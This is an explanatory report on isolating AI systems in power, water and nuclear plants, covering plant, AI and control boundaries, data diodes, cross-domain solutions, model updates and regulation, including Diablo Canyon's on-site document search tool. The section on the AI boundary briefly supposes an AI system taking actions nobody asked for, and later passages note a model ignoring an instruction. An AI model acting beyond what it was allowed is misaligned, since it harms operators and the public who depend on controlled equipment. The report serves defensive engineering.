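# Air-gapping and physical isolation of AI systems in critical industrial environments

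## What does air-gapping an AI system mean?

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and the networks its owner trusts less. Data, software and commands reach an air-gapped system only when somebody carries them there or when they pass through a tightly controlled device. Governments, research laboratories and operators of critical infrastructure use air gaps to block remote attackers and stop sensitive data from leaking. In industry, a breach can also cause physical harm, because the air-gapped computers run turbines, furnaces, robots and pumps.

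Air-gapping is harder to define for AI systems. An AI system in a plant may be connected to the model's supplier, the plant's data, and the machines it adjusts. A manager who calls the system "air-gapped" may have cut any one of these connections and left the others in place.

A water utility that pumps drinking water into a large hilltop tank above a town can run its pumps when electricity is cheaper and cleaner, rather than whenever the tank runs low. Pumping accounts for up to 80% of the energy that municipal water systems use, according to *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025). The same paper notes that machine learning often beats hand-designed pumping schedules but lacks performance guarantees, which limits its use in real infrastructure. The utility might therefore use an AI system only as an adviser. Each evening, the system would forecast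 the town's demand and recommend the tank levels at which the pumps should start and stop the next day. An operator would read the recommendation and decide whether to follow it.

### The equipment, level by level

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by the US standards institute NIST, counts industrial control systems, building automation and transport systems as OT. At the pumping station, the central piece of OT is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs the control program for a machine or process. In a repeating loop, a sensor measures the water level, the program compares it with a setpoint (a target value), and the PLC starts or stops a pump. The AI adviser recommends setpoints, and changing a setpoint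 changes what the pumps do without altering the program.

Many plants also have a safety system, which is equipment independent of normal control that brings the process to a safe state when it passes set limits. Chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants typically have fully engineered safety systems, while a pumping station might have only a float switch near the rim of the tank that cuts power to the pumps whatever the PLC is doing. According to NIST, designers historically air-gapped safety systems from the rest of the control system so that a fault in one could not disable the other. Some modern designs let the two exchange data. Air gaps inside a plant are therefore an old idea, and they matter for AI as much as the gap around the plant does.

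Engineers often describe a plant's systems in layers called Purdue levels, which run from sensors and motors at the bottom (0) to business networks at the top (4 and 5). In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), used these levels to sort the ways infrastructure operators use or might use AI. The table follows CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), with the pumping station added.

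| Purdue level | What it contains | At the pumping station | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors, valves | Tank level sensor, pumps | None of its own; supplies data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as PLCs | The PLC that starts and stops the pumps | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
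| 2 | Supervision of one process, including operators' screens | The screen that shows tank and pumps | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site, including databases of past readings | Years of levels, flows and pump running times | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Billing, purchasing, email | Language models and AI agents for office workflows; joint analysis of plant and office data |

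The pump adviser belongs at Level 3. According to CISA and its partners, predictive models are typical of Levels 0 to 3, while large language models usually work at Levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. But this is changing. In *From Rule-based to Agentic* (2026), a study of the urban drainage system in Chaohu, China, a language model works right next to the controllers, proposing corrections to the pump commands for seven stations.

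The agencies warn that suppliers now sell some OT devices with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. A utility that buys such a controller for Level 1 could also be installing a link that bypasses every level above it. By contrast, under the Purdue scheme, NIST recommends firewall rules that allow traffic only between adjacent levels, so that an office computer at Level 4 can never reach a PLC directly.

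### What counts as a gap

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) strictly defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and where data is transferred only by hand, under human control. For example, a person might carry a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room. By this standard, even a data diode, which uses hardware to restrict data flow to one direction, does not create an air gap, because data moves without anyone carrying it.

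Common usage is looser. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) counts a system as air-gapped if it is disconnected "physically or logically", and TechTarget, a trade publisher, lists "logical air gaps" that rely on encryption and access rights within a single network. Under this looser meaning, a vendor could describe the pump adviser as air-gapped even if it shares a network switch with the utility's email. A setting would then keep the two apart, and an administrator could change it by mistake, or an intruder could change it using the administrator's stolen password.

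On 28 July, CISA (2026) announced advice on isolating vital systems, which it had published with the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the FBI and other partners. The advice, part of ASD's *CI Fortify* programme, uses more careful vocabulary, treating physical separation and isolation as distinct concepts.

An OT network is physically separate if it shares no switches, routers, repeaters, computing hardware or other active equipment with other networks. If the pump adviser runs on the same physical server as the payroll software, it is not physically separate, however strict the software barrier between them. Similarly, nobody should be able to control the plant's backup generators from a less critical network.

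Isolation means a plant can keep operating while disconnected from other networks. A station could have its own switches and servers and still be unable to do this, because its staff log in through a directory at head office or its clocks take the time from the internet. If the adviser fetches tomorrow's weather from an online service, its forecasts become worthless once the plant is disconnected, even though the pumps keep running. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025), the introduction to the programme, set a demanding target that operators should be able to isolate their vital systems for three months while keeping critical services going. Separation has to come first, because a utility cannot disconnect a switch that both networks depend on.

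Logical segmentation, the division of a shared network by software settings, satisfies neither definition. It usually takes the form of a virtual local area network (VLAN), which lets one switch behave like several. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners rate such controls "minimally effective" for separating vital systems from the rest, and accept them only as an interim measure. They reach the same conclusion about newer systems that configure whole networks from central software, because these provide logical separation without the assurance of separate hardware. At the pumping station, traffic from the PLC and traffic from the office would pass through the same device, and whoever administers that device could connect the two networks.

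The agencies acknowledge that not every site can be cut off. Some operators have sites scattered over a wide area and depend on a telephone company's lines. The agencies recommend that these operators use strong encryption on dedicated devices and treat the carrier's network as potentially hostile. A water utility with forty small pumping stations is likely to be in this position, and its stations are not air-gapped, even if they are well protected.

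### Three boundaries

Definitions of this kind specify how complete an air gap must be, but not where it is. In a plant that uses AI, it could be in any of three places.

The **plant boundary** separates the plant from outside networks, including the utility's own office network. It protects the pumps and the town's water supply from remote attackers. Most people who call a plant air-gapped mean that it is isolated at this boundary.

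The **AI boundary** separates the AI system from outside networks, including the vendor's cloud. It protects the model and any plant data the system holds from theft and sabotage, and it protects outside computers if the AI system starts taking actions nobody asked for. The pump adviser has this boundary if it runs entirely on a server in the control building, but not if it sends tank readings to a data centre for analysis. CISA and its partners advise operators to ask vendors whether their products can run on site, or at least without continuous internet access.

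The **control boundary** runs between the AI system and the plant's controls. It protects the plant's equipment from the AI system's errors and from anyone who has taken over the AI system. In the strictest version, no cable connects the AI system to the programmable logic controller (PLC), and an operator reads a number from one screen and types it into another. A common compromise lets the AI system read the plant's data but not write anything back. The agencies prefer that the plant push data out to the AI system, so that the AI system doesn't need standing access to the plant.

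These boundaries depend on each other, because removing the direct connection between any two of the outside world, the plant and the AI system still leaves a path through the third. Suppose the utility removes the station's internet connection but lets the adviser keep its link to the vendor, and also connects it by cable to the PLC. An intruder who breaks into the vendor's service can then try to reach the pumps through the adviser. To cut the station off from the outside, the utility has to remove both the station's own connection and one of the adviser's two links. If it removes the vendor link, the adviser can still command the pumps, whereas if it removes the PLC cable, the adviser can still send data to the vendor.

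### Which boundary stops which failure

The next table compares the three boundaries on five things that could go wrong at the pumping station. In each column, the utility has closed only that boundary and left the other two open.

| Failure | Plant boundary | AI boundary | Control boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Remote intruder** changes the pump settings | Partly: closes the direct route, leaves the route through the AI system | Partly: closes only the route through the AI system | Partly: blocks commands sent through the AI system, leaves the direct route |
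| **Leaked plant data** | Partly: protects data on the plant's own network, but not the AI system's copy | Partly: protects the AI system's copy only | No, as long as the AI system receives readings |
| **Tampered update** to the AI model | No, if the update comes over the vendor link or on a USB drive | Partly: stops online delivery, but not a file that staff carry in | Partly: the update gets in, but can do no more than give bad advice |
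| **Wrong setpoint** that the AI system sends to the PLC | No | No | Yes |
| **Operator misled** by the AI system's advice | No | No | No |

Remote intrusion is the best documented of these failures. In July 2026 hackers attacked water systems in several US states, and some utilities issued boil-water notices and switched to manual operation (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). Groups with links to Iran were suspected (Jones, 2026, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water systems*). In a case closer to the example, Antipov (2026), writing on a Russian trade site in *Иностранные хакеры меняли настройки насосов в двух водоканалах*, described foreign hackers who changed pump settings at two water utilities, and blamed industrial equipment that anyone could reach from the internet. Closing the plant boundary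 removes this exposure, provided no AI system offers a way around the boundary.

Leaks are harder to contain because AI systems need copies of data that used to stay in one place. CISA and its partners distinguish two kinds of data. Network diagrams, equipment inventories and control logic remain useful to an attacker for years. Pressure, flow and temperature readings were short-lived until operators began to train models on them. A trained model can retain statistical traces of these readings long after the plant would have discarded them. If the vendor takes the pump adviser's model away to improve it, some information about the town's water use may go with it.

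An AI system can send wrong setpoints without an attacker being involved. Suppose the utility has closed the plant boundary and the AI boundary properly. After a year of good advice from the AI system, the utility lets it write the start and stop levels directly to the PLC to save the operator some typing. One evening the model underestimates the next day's demand and sets the start level too low. When a water main bursts in the morning, the tank is nearly empty. The gap around the station could not stop the command, which travelled from the server to the PLC to the pump without leaving the station. The float switch did not help either, because the engineers installed it to prevent an overflow. NIST notes that devices guarding the border between zones do not stop an intruder from moving within a zone. The same limit applies to an AI system with write access to the controls, because it is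 already inside the zone.

Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers, describes a wastewater works where an AI application runs on a plant controller and continuously adjusts the air supply to the treatment basin without staff intervention. The company reports up to 31% less airflow and savings of more than $100,000 a year. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but they show why a plant might want such a system. An air gap around the works would keep outsiders from reaching the application, but the application would still control the air supply. CISA and its partners urge caution with AI that acts directly on controls, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and they recommend limiting such control where no human is in the loop.

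Some designs fall between physically disconnecting a system and giving it free write access. *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, by Pakala and Diedrich, describes a prototype built around a pumped water tank, following a scheme from NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries. Optimisation software outside the control system can read the plant's values but can only request changes, such as closing the valve that feeds the tank. One server checks the requester's identity and whether it is allowed to make that request. A second server matches the request to a particular valve and checks the state of the plant. In the prototype, it refuses to close the valve if the water is already below the midpoint between the tank's upper and lower limits. Both servers log every step.

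A gate like this would stop some of the pump adviser's worst errors, but it would let through an unwise setpoint if the plant's owner had not thought to write a rule against it.

It also matters where the rule is enforced. The Chaohu researchers instruct their language model never to switch off a running pump. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the adjusted value for each pump must be at least as large as the original. That makes sense for drainage, where the danger is a flood and running an unnecessary pump only wastes electricity. At a station that fills a tank, the same rule could cause an overflow. The model may also fail to follow the instruction. The rule works as a boundary only if it is enforced outside the model, for example by a few lines of ordinary code between the model and the pumps that compare the two values and reject any violation.

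No boundary in the table stops bad advice, because the operator can carry it across. Even the strictest arrangement, in which a person types in every number, depends entirely on that person's judgement. If the operator at the pumping station types in a bad start level, the PLC treats it like any other number. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) places its simulator "upstream of any field actuation": an engineer proposes a few control plans, the simulator predicts the result of each, and the engineer compares them before anyone touches the plant. Its predictions for ammonium, nitrate and oxygen beat the simple assumption that nothing will change, but its predictions for nitrous oxide and suspended solids do not keep that advantage over the full forecast. The engineer has to know which of the five to trust. This is harder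 with language models, which can produce plausible but false answers, and the agencies conclude that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

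## How is an isolated AI system built and kept supplied?

An AI system that predicts breakdowns needs a small, constant flow of readings from the machine it monitors. A few times a year, it also needs a large file containing a new model or a software patch. An isolated plant can send the readings over a one-way cable and have staff carry the files in by hand. The main difficulty is keeping these two routes from becoming an ordinary network connection.

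CISA and its partners illustrate their advice with a fictional company whose industrial generator breaks down too often. The company wants an AI system to detect likely failures 30 days ahead. It will consider the project a success if downtime falls by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. If the predictions are wrong, the company may replace good equipment. The agencies do not specify the wiring, but their advice suggests a layout like the one below.

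### From the generator to the operator's screen

Sensors measure the generator's vibration, temperature and voltage. Local controllers use these readings to run the generator, whether or not the AI system is working. A database called a historian stores each reading with the time it was taken. The model also needs maintenance records, because a vibration pattern is of little use until someone has matched it to a fault, such as a bearing that later cracked. If those records are in an office system, staff have to bring them in separately.

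The historian then pushes a copy of the readings to the server that runs the AI model. Because the plant's side opens the connection and controls what is sent, the AI server needs no password for the historian and cannot request anything from it. CISA and its partners suggest sending only the features or summaries that the model needs. For vibration, that could mean one overall strength figure a minute rather than thousands of raw samples a second. In the generator example, they also cap data collection at 80% of the network's bandwidth, which leaves room for other traffic.

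The model runs on the AI server inside the plant, and its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are stored on a local disk. It estimates the chance that the generator will fail in the next 30 days. Simple statistical software checks these forecasts for outliers. A log records every input and output with a timestamp, so that engineers can later work out why the system raised an alarm.

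The forecast then appears on an operator's screen. The agencies require false alarms to be rare. If the generator fails once in two years and the model checks it every day, even a 1% false alarm rate on healthy days would give the operator about seven false alarms for every real failure. The operator therefore needs to know which readings triggered an alarm and have another way to check them, such as a handheld vibration sensor.

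CISA and its partners would ideally show the AI system's performance on the screens that operators already use, but those screens are part of the control network. If the link from the historian to the AI server is physically one-way, it cannot carry data back to them, so the operator needs a second screen connected only to the AI server. Adding a return cable for convenience would reopen the control network's boundary.

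### Five designs compared

The company has to choose how to link the historian to the AI server and the plant to the outside world. The table lists five designs, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Design | What the hardware prevents | What depends on settings and people |
|---|---|---|
| Full air gap | Any transfer over a network, in either direction | Everything that people carry in or out |
| Data diode | Any transfer against the permitted direction | What crosses in the permitted direction, and whether it arrives complete |
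| Cross-domain solution | Reverse flow on each one-way path; in stricter designs, badly structured data too | The rules on content, the software filters, and who approves a transfer |
| Outgoing-only transfer through a buffer zone | Nothing, unless the outgoing link is a diode | Firewall rules, passwords and patches |
| Logical segmentation | Nothing | Everything, including who administers the shared switches |

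The example calls for processing in near-real time, which rules out a full air gap with readings carried across by hand. A daily transfer would otherwise suit the generator, since a 30-day warning loses little from a day's delay. Each transfer also adds risk because, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), a USB drive moved between two systems creates a temporary connection that malware can use.

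If a plant still relies on logical segmentation, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners insist that staff manage the shared switches only from the most trusted part of the network, never from the office side.

### How a data diode works

A data diode is a fibre-optic link that carries light in only one direction, whereas a normal link carries it in both, usually along two strands of glass. The sending side has a light source, the receiving side has a light detector, and there is no path back, so an intruder who completely controls the receiving computer still cannot send anything through the diode. A firewall gives a weaker guarantee because it blocks traffic with software, and an intruder who finds a flaw in that software can change the rules.

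*Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) describes a diode that Story and den Besten built from ordinary parts for about $70, compared with more than $100,000 for some commercial diodes. The researchers ran fibre between two media converters, small boxes that turn electrical network signals into light and back, and covered the receiving box's transmitter with electrical tape.

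Which way a diode should point depends on what the operator wants to protect. An outward diode lets data leave but blocks commands from outside, while an inward one lets data enter but stops spyware inside from sending anything out. For the generator, the company would point the diode from the historian to the AI server, so a faulty or hijacked AI system could not reach the controls.

Most network protocols rely on replies, and several of them fail in turn when an engineer plugs in a diode:

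- Network devices first negotiate a speed, and the sender will not transmit unless its own detector picks up a signal. Story and den Besten split the sender's light and looped part of it back to the sender.
- The sender then broadcasts a question to find the receiver's hardware address. No answer can return, so an engineer has to enter the address by hand or set the program to broadcast all its data.
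- TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, opens each connection with a three-message handshake. The sender asks to connect, the receiver agrees, and the sender confirms. Across a diode, the second message never arrives, so the sender never transmits any data.

Programs written for diodes use UDP instead, a simpler protocol that sends packets of data without waiting for an answer. Older industrial equipment may not be able to switch to UDP. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes a workaround for two common industrial protocols, Modbus/TCP and DNP3. A proxy program on the sending side acts as the distant receiver, completing the handshake and acknowledging each message, and passes the content across the diode. A second proxy on the far side opens a new connection to the real destination and sends nothing back across the diode.

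The equipment then works as usual, but an acknowledgement now means only that the nearby proxy received the message, so the equipment gets one even if the computer on the far side has crashed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a badly installed diode can disrupt operations, for example by dropping handshakes, and tell operators to get expert advice before installing one.

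Without a return path, the receiver also cannot request retransmission of lost packets. To measure the effect, Story and den Besten sent one gigabit (125 megabytes) of random data across their diode 10,000 times for each program and setting. With netcat, a simple standard tool, 93.89% of the transfers succeeded. At that rate, a plant that sent one such file an hour would lose one or two a day.

In tests on Linux with a minimal custom program, 99.99% of the losses were caused by the receiving program reading packets too slowly, which made its buffer overflow, and not by the fibre. Slowing the sender down did not always help. When the receiving program used a single thread to read packets and write them out, 99.61% of transfers succeeded at full speed, but only 32.62% succeeded when the sender was limited to 500 megabits a second.

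Packets also tended to disappear in clusters, so a spare copy sent right after the original could disappear with it. Story and den Besten then wrote pydiode, a program that sends packets in blocks of 100 and sends each block twice. It finishes by sending a checksum, a short code computed from all the data, which the receiver recomputes to detect damage. With this repetition, every transfer in their tests succeeded, though each took about twice as long.

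The receiving side can use a checksum to detect a damaged file, but it cannot report the damage to the sending side. Somebody has to check the data arriving at the AI server for gaps, because a missing hour of vibration readings could be the hour in which a bearing began to fail. The tests also ran on desktop computers, not industrial ones, and the Macs crashed after 35 to 71 hours of continuous sending. Manufacturers of commercial diodes do not publish reliability figures, so a buyer cannot tell how much more reliable the expensive products are.

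### Why two opposed diodes are not enough

After studying the forecasts, the vendor might eventually want to send a revised alarm threshold back to the AI server. To allow this, the company could install a second diode that points inward and run software on the trusted side to read incoming messages and coordinate the two flows. In *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies call this design an "anti-pattern", meaning a tempting solution that engineers should avoid.

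Each diode still passes data in only one direction, but together they make a two-way connection, so the plant's security depends on software again. An attacker can send a malformed message in through one diode. If the message exploits a flaw in the software that reads it, the attacker's code runs on the trusted side and can send its results out through the other diode.

The NCSC's minimum for a safer design is that hardware must verify the structure of untrusted content before any software on the trusted side reads it. A revised alarm threshold could meet this standard if it were sent in a fixed-length message, with the generator's number in one place and the threshold in another, so that a simple circuit could reject anything else. A complete AI model is much less suitable, because a circuit might confirm the file's layout but could not check whether the millions of numbers inside make a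 good model.

Older guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate is less strict. It describes a pair of diodes, surrounded by servers with separate filters for each direction, as a common way to build a two-way cross-domain solution. A plant could meet that description with filters made entirely of software, which the NCSC would not accept. The Australian agency contributed to the NCSC's principles, yet its own July 2026 advice still refers readers to the older guide. A plant that expects skilled attackers should follow the NCSC's stricter rule, because software filters have flaws, and Story and den Besten note that AI is speeding up the discovery of such flaws.

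A full cross-domain solution does much more than join two diodes. It blocks all traffic by default. For each flow the owner permits, it ends the incoming connection and starts a new one, so the original packets never reach the trusted network. It can convert files into another format to remove hidden content, then check the result against a description of the expected content. It also raises an alert or blocks the flow if the volume or timing of the traffic looks wrong. An ordinary network gateway mostly controls who may connect to what, and inspects the content less closely.

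Even so, the Australian Signals Directorate concedes that a cross-domain solution can reduce leaks of complex data but is unlikely to stop them all, because there are practically unlimited ways to hide one message inside another. The agency also warns that such a system is likely to cost far more to run than other systems of its size, and suggests first looking for ways to do without one.

The NCSC has since moved away from treating cross-domain security as a product that a plant can buy and install. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) presents it as a way of designing data flows, "not just a single appliance" between two networks. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the new approach as a pipeline in which each step adds some confidence in the data, and reports that the NCSC is retiring its older import and export designs. Any of this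 would be hard to justify for the generator, because a technician can type in the change if the vendor revises one threshold a month.

### Sending data out through a buffer zone

Head office may want to see the generator's readings, and the vendor may need them to retrain the model as the machine ages. Plants usually share them through a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a separate network segment between the plant and the office. The NCSC recommends copying the plant's historian to a second historian in this zone through a one-way transfer. Office systems then authenticate to query the copy and never contact the original.

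The protection depends on how the plant makes the transfer one-way. A firewall can allow only connections that the plant opens, which is worth doing because it stops outsiders from opening their own. But a TCP connection carries replies whichever side opened it, so an intruder who controls the copy in the buffer zone can still send a malicious reply to the plant's historian. Replacing the firewall with a diode blocks all replies.

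If the company has to disconnect the plant during an attack, the NCSC's principles allow a diode that carries readings outward to stay in service. Head office can then keep monitoring the generator, but no one there, including an intruder, can send it commands.

Sometimes a vendor needs to reach the AI server, for example to diagnose a fault. The NCSC recommends a brokered connection for this. The vendor logs in to a gateway in the buffer zone, which relays the session to the server. Staff switch the route on only while somebody needs it. This is a sensible way to provide remote support, but the AI system is not isolated while the route is on.

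### Shared services that join the networks again

A plant can buy good diodes and still connect its networks by accident. On their test bench, Story and den Besten ran an ordinary two-way network cable alongside the diode so that the sending computer could control the receiving one during the experiments. A cable like that was harmless there but would make the diode pointless in a plant.

More often, the link is a background service that both networks use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list the services to look for, and the table applies their list to the generator's AI server. Each service can give an intruder a way in, and losing it can cause problems when the plant disconnects.

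| Shared service | While the networks are connected | After the plant disconnects |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (user accounts) | An intruder who controls the office directory can create an account on the AI server | Staff may be unable to log in |
| Time | A false time signal can scramble the order of the readings | Clocks drift, and readings from different sensors no longer line up |
| Storage | Anyone who controls the shared disks can alter or encrypt the model | The server loses its files |
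| Backup | The backup software can read every file, and overwrite files when it restores them | Engineers cannot restore an earlier model |
| Virtual machines | Anyone who controls the host computer controls every virtual machine on it | The AI server stops if its host is on the office side |
| Certificates (digital proofs of identity) | An intruder can issue a certificate to a fake server | Certificates expire, and programs refuse to connect |
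| Document store | An intruder can replace firmware or configuration files | Engineers lack the files they need to rebuild a system |

The plant therefore needs its own version of each service. AI software can add dependencies that are harder to find, such as a licence check over the internet each time the program starts. CISA and its partners warn that when vendors are not open about their products, operators may not know which functions make outside connections. A hidden licence check might cause no problems until somebody restarts the server weeks after the plant has disconnected.

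The best way to find these dependencies is to disconnect the plant on purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regular tests that isolate all the vital systems together, because testing one system alone may miss its dependence on another. A plant can work up to full isolation in stages. In the agencies' example, a fictional electricity company first cuts off remote workers, then remote access from within its own premises, then the links to its office network. Next it cuts its less important links to other utilities, and finally it isolates the vital systems completely.

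After the plant disconnects from the office network, staff need to check that it stays disconnected. Engineers can inspect the routing tables, which routers use to direct traffic. An entry for the office network in a plant router's table suggests that a connection still exists or could easily return. Monitoring tools can also try to contact the office from the plant, and the plant from the office, and raise an alarm if they succeed. Using a separate tool on each side makes sense, because a computer cabled to both networks would itself connect them.

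These checks find only the routes somebody thought to test. The NCSC gives the example of an unsecured radio link inside the plant, which may not appear on any network diagram but is still a way in.

### Bringing in a new model or patch

If the system's only link sends data out, someone has to carry a new model in by hand. Suppose that after two years the vendor retrains the generator model on more recent readings and offers the company the new version.

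The company first has to establish where the file came from. CISA and its partners advise operators to require a list of a product's software components and details of where its AI models come from. To check that nobody has altered the file on the way, the vendor can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and the plant can compute it again on arrival and compare the two. An attacker who replaces the model on a drive can also replace a hash stored there, so the vendor should send the hash by a different route.

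A digital signature is better. The vendor signs the file with a secret key, and the plant checks the signature with a matching public key that it obtained earlier. This proves who signed the file and that it has not changed since. The model may still be unsafe, because an intruder could have tampered with it before the vendor signed it.

NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) recommends that companies use only drives they own, label them, lock them away and limit their use to named people. Staff should turn off the feature that automatically runs programs from a drive when it is plugged in, and write-protect the drive when the plant only needs to read from it. They should also reformat a drive before using it in a different environment. Otherwise the drive that brought in the model could later carry files out.

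Staff scan the drive on a separate machine before connecting it to the AI server. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026) tells organisations to scan for malicious and active content, and to quarantine anything that fails until someone has reviewed it. Active content matters because some model file formats can contain code that runs when a computer opens the file. The scanning machine may stop receiving updates when the plant disconnects, and then miss recent malware. Even an up-to-date scanner only looks for harmful code, so it won't detect a model that makes bad forecasts.

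Only a trial can show whether the forecasts are good. CISA and its partners recommend trying the model first on test equipment, then on realistic copies of the plant's systems, and only then in the plant. For the generator, engineers could run the past two years of readings through the old and new models, then count how many failures each predicted 30 days ahead and how many false alarms each raised.

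This trial has two weaknesses. If the generator failed only once in those two years, the replay provides plenty of evidence about false alarms but almost none about missed failures. To test for those, the company would need records from similar generators, probably from the vendor. The agencies also advise against exposing real plant data on test systems, which a replay does, so the test system needs the same protection as the real one.

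If the new model passes, a manager approves the change and someone records it. The Australian Signals Directorate wants the log of each transfer to show who authorised it, what moved, where, when, why and how. It also wants staff to check at least part of the log every month. These checks could reveal, for example, that a technician has been bringing in files at night.

The company should also be able to undo the update, so it should keep the old model together with the software versions and settings it ran on. Without them, the old model may not work if the update has changed the format of the readings. For the first few weeks, the company could run both models and show the operator only the old one's alarms. Security patches can follow the same route, though known flaws remain unfixed during testing.

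If both versions prove unreliable, the company needs a fallback that doesn't use AI. CISA and its partners advise operators to decide in advance how poor the results must be before they switch. For the generator, the fallback is to service it after a fixed number of running hours.

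## Where do power, water and nuclear operators isolate AI systems?

The main US rules for nuclear plants, the power grid, pipelines and waterworks do not require operators to air-gap an AI system. They protect the equipment that runs the plant, and an AI system falls under them only if it connects to that equipment or could disrupt it. Nuclear operators, who face the strictest rules, have so far used language models for paperwork and kept them away from the controls.

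Operators can face inspections and fines for breaking binding rules, but not for ignoring advice. The CI Fortify programme's plan for disconnecting in an emergency is only advice, although it is more demanding than most of the binding rules.

### Nuclear plants

Every operator of a US power reactor must follow a cybersecurity plan that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has approved, according to the commission's inspector general (NRC OIG, 2026). The regulation behind these plans, 10 CFR 73.54, dates from 2009. Its text (eCFR, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*) covers the computers and networks used for a plant's safety, security and emergency functions, and any support system that could harm those functions if an attacker took it over. Operators must provide "high assurance" of adequate protection, build several layers of defence, and evaluate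 any change to protected equipment before making it.

The regulation doesn't mention air gaps, data diodes or one-way traffic. It sets the result, and each operator proposes how to achieve it.

Regulatory Guide 5.71, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023), describes one method the NRC accepts. Its model architecture has five levels, numbered in the opposite direction to the Purdue levels, from the internet at Level 0 to safety and control systems at Level 4. Between Levels 4 and 3, and between Levels 3 and 2, data may flow only to the lower level. A computer at a lower level may not open a connection to a higher one.

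Under this architecture, the AI server that predicts generator failures could sit at Level 2, with its forecasts on a separate screen as before.

Operators may use other methods if these satisfy the regulation. But once an operator writes one-way flow into its plan, it needs the commission's approval for any change that makes the plan less effective, so voluntary guidance can become a firm commitment at a particular plant.

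The NRC's June 2026 draft guide, *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, groups AI with remote and autonomous operation as "novel technologies". An operator that wants to use one must confirm through two analyses that its network defences are sufficient. One traces how an attacker could move through the plant's systems to compromise an important function, and the other works through the technical steps of such an attack.

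For the generator model, analysts would ask what an intruder could do after taking over the AI server. If the server only receives readings through a diode, the intruder could go no further over the network and could only give the maintenance crew bad advice. If the model could adjust the flow of water to the reactor's steam generators, the analysts would have to trace the attack through to the pumps and valves. The draft mentions that operators "may" use data diodes, so the case for isolating an AI system would depend on this analysis.

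The draft guide supports a newer regulation, 10 CFR 73.110, which requires "reasonable assurance" and scales protection to the possible consequences of an attack. The draft would extend this option to plants licensed under the older rules. In the same month, the NRC proposed wider changes to its security rules in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), partly to reduce the regulatory burden. If it adopts both, operators will have more freedom to decide how much isolation an AI system needs, and inspectors will have to judge the reasoning behind each decision.

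### The AI system at Diablo Canyon

The best-documented AI system on site at a US nuclear plant is at Diablo Canyon in California, which Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) runs. The plant has millions of pages of records from more than 40 years, many of them converted from microfiche. A PG&E executive told Utility Dive that a single operational problem could mean "hours or days of work" searching these records. PG&E estimated that its staff spent about 15,000 hours a year on such searches, roughly equivalent to seven or eight full-time employees.

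PG&E chose Neutron Enterprise, a tool from a local start-up called Atomic Canyon. Text recognition makes scanned pages searchable. A model trained on nuclear documents then looks for passages that match the meaning of a question, even if the wording differs, and the system can briefly summarize what it finds.

The software runs on eight Nvidia H100 processors at the plant. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) reports that PG&E and Atomic Canyon said they were installing it without cloud access so that sensitive internal documents would not leave the site. The first users searched only public NRC documents. Regular use began in August 2025, according to KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon's future to an independent safety committee* (2026).

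PG&E describes Neutron as a "copilot" and not a decision-maker. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told The Markup there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear power plant "right now". If a search fails, staff can go back to the old databases and paper files. Neutron can get a summary wrong, but it does not alter the documents, so a worker can check the summary against the original procedure.

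The isolation at Diablo Canyon therefore mainly protects the plant's documents. PG&E has cut the AI system's link to the cloud and kept people between the system and the plant's controls. The system may not be air-gapped, because a server without cloud access may still share switches with the office network, and an intruder on that network might reach the documents through the server.

The state-appointed Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee learned of the project from media reports, its lawyer told The Markup. Its representatives then made two fact-finding visits, and the committee concluded that it had no safety concerns. KCBX reported that after another visit in December 2025, a consultant to the committee again found no significant concerns but recommended frequent reviews because the technology could affect the safety of the plant's operations.

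Regulators offered little specific guidance at the time. A 2024 study that the NRC commissioned from the Southwest Research Institute found fewer than 100 AI-related gaps in the agency's rules, but no practical AI standards from outside bodies that could help fill them.

By October 2026, companies had offered AI tools to nearly all 94 US reactors and most had accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The language models from the two suppliers it discusses, Atomic Canyon and Nuclearn, produce output for people and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

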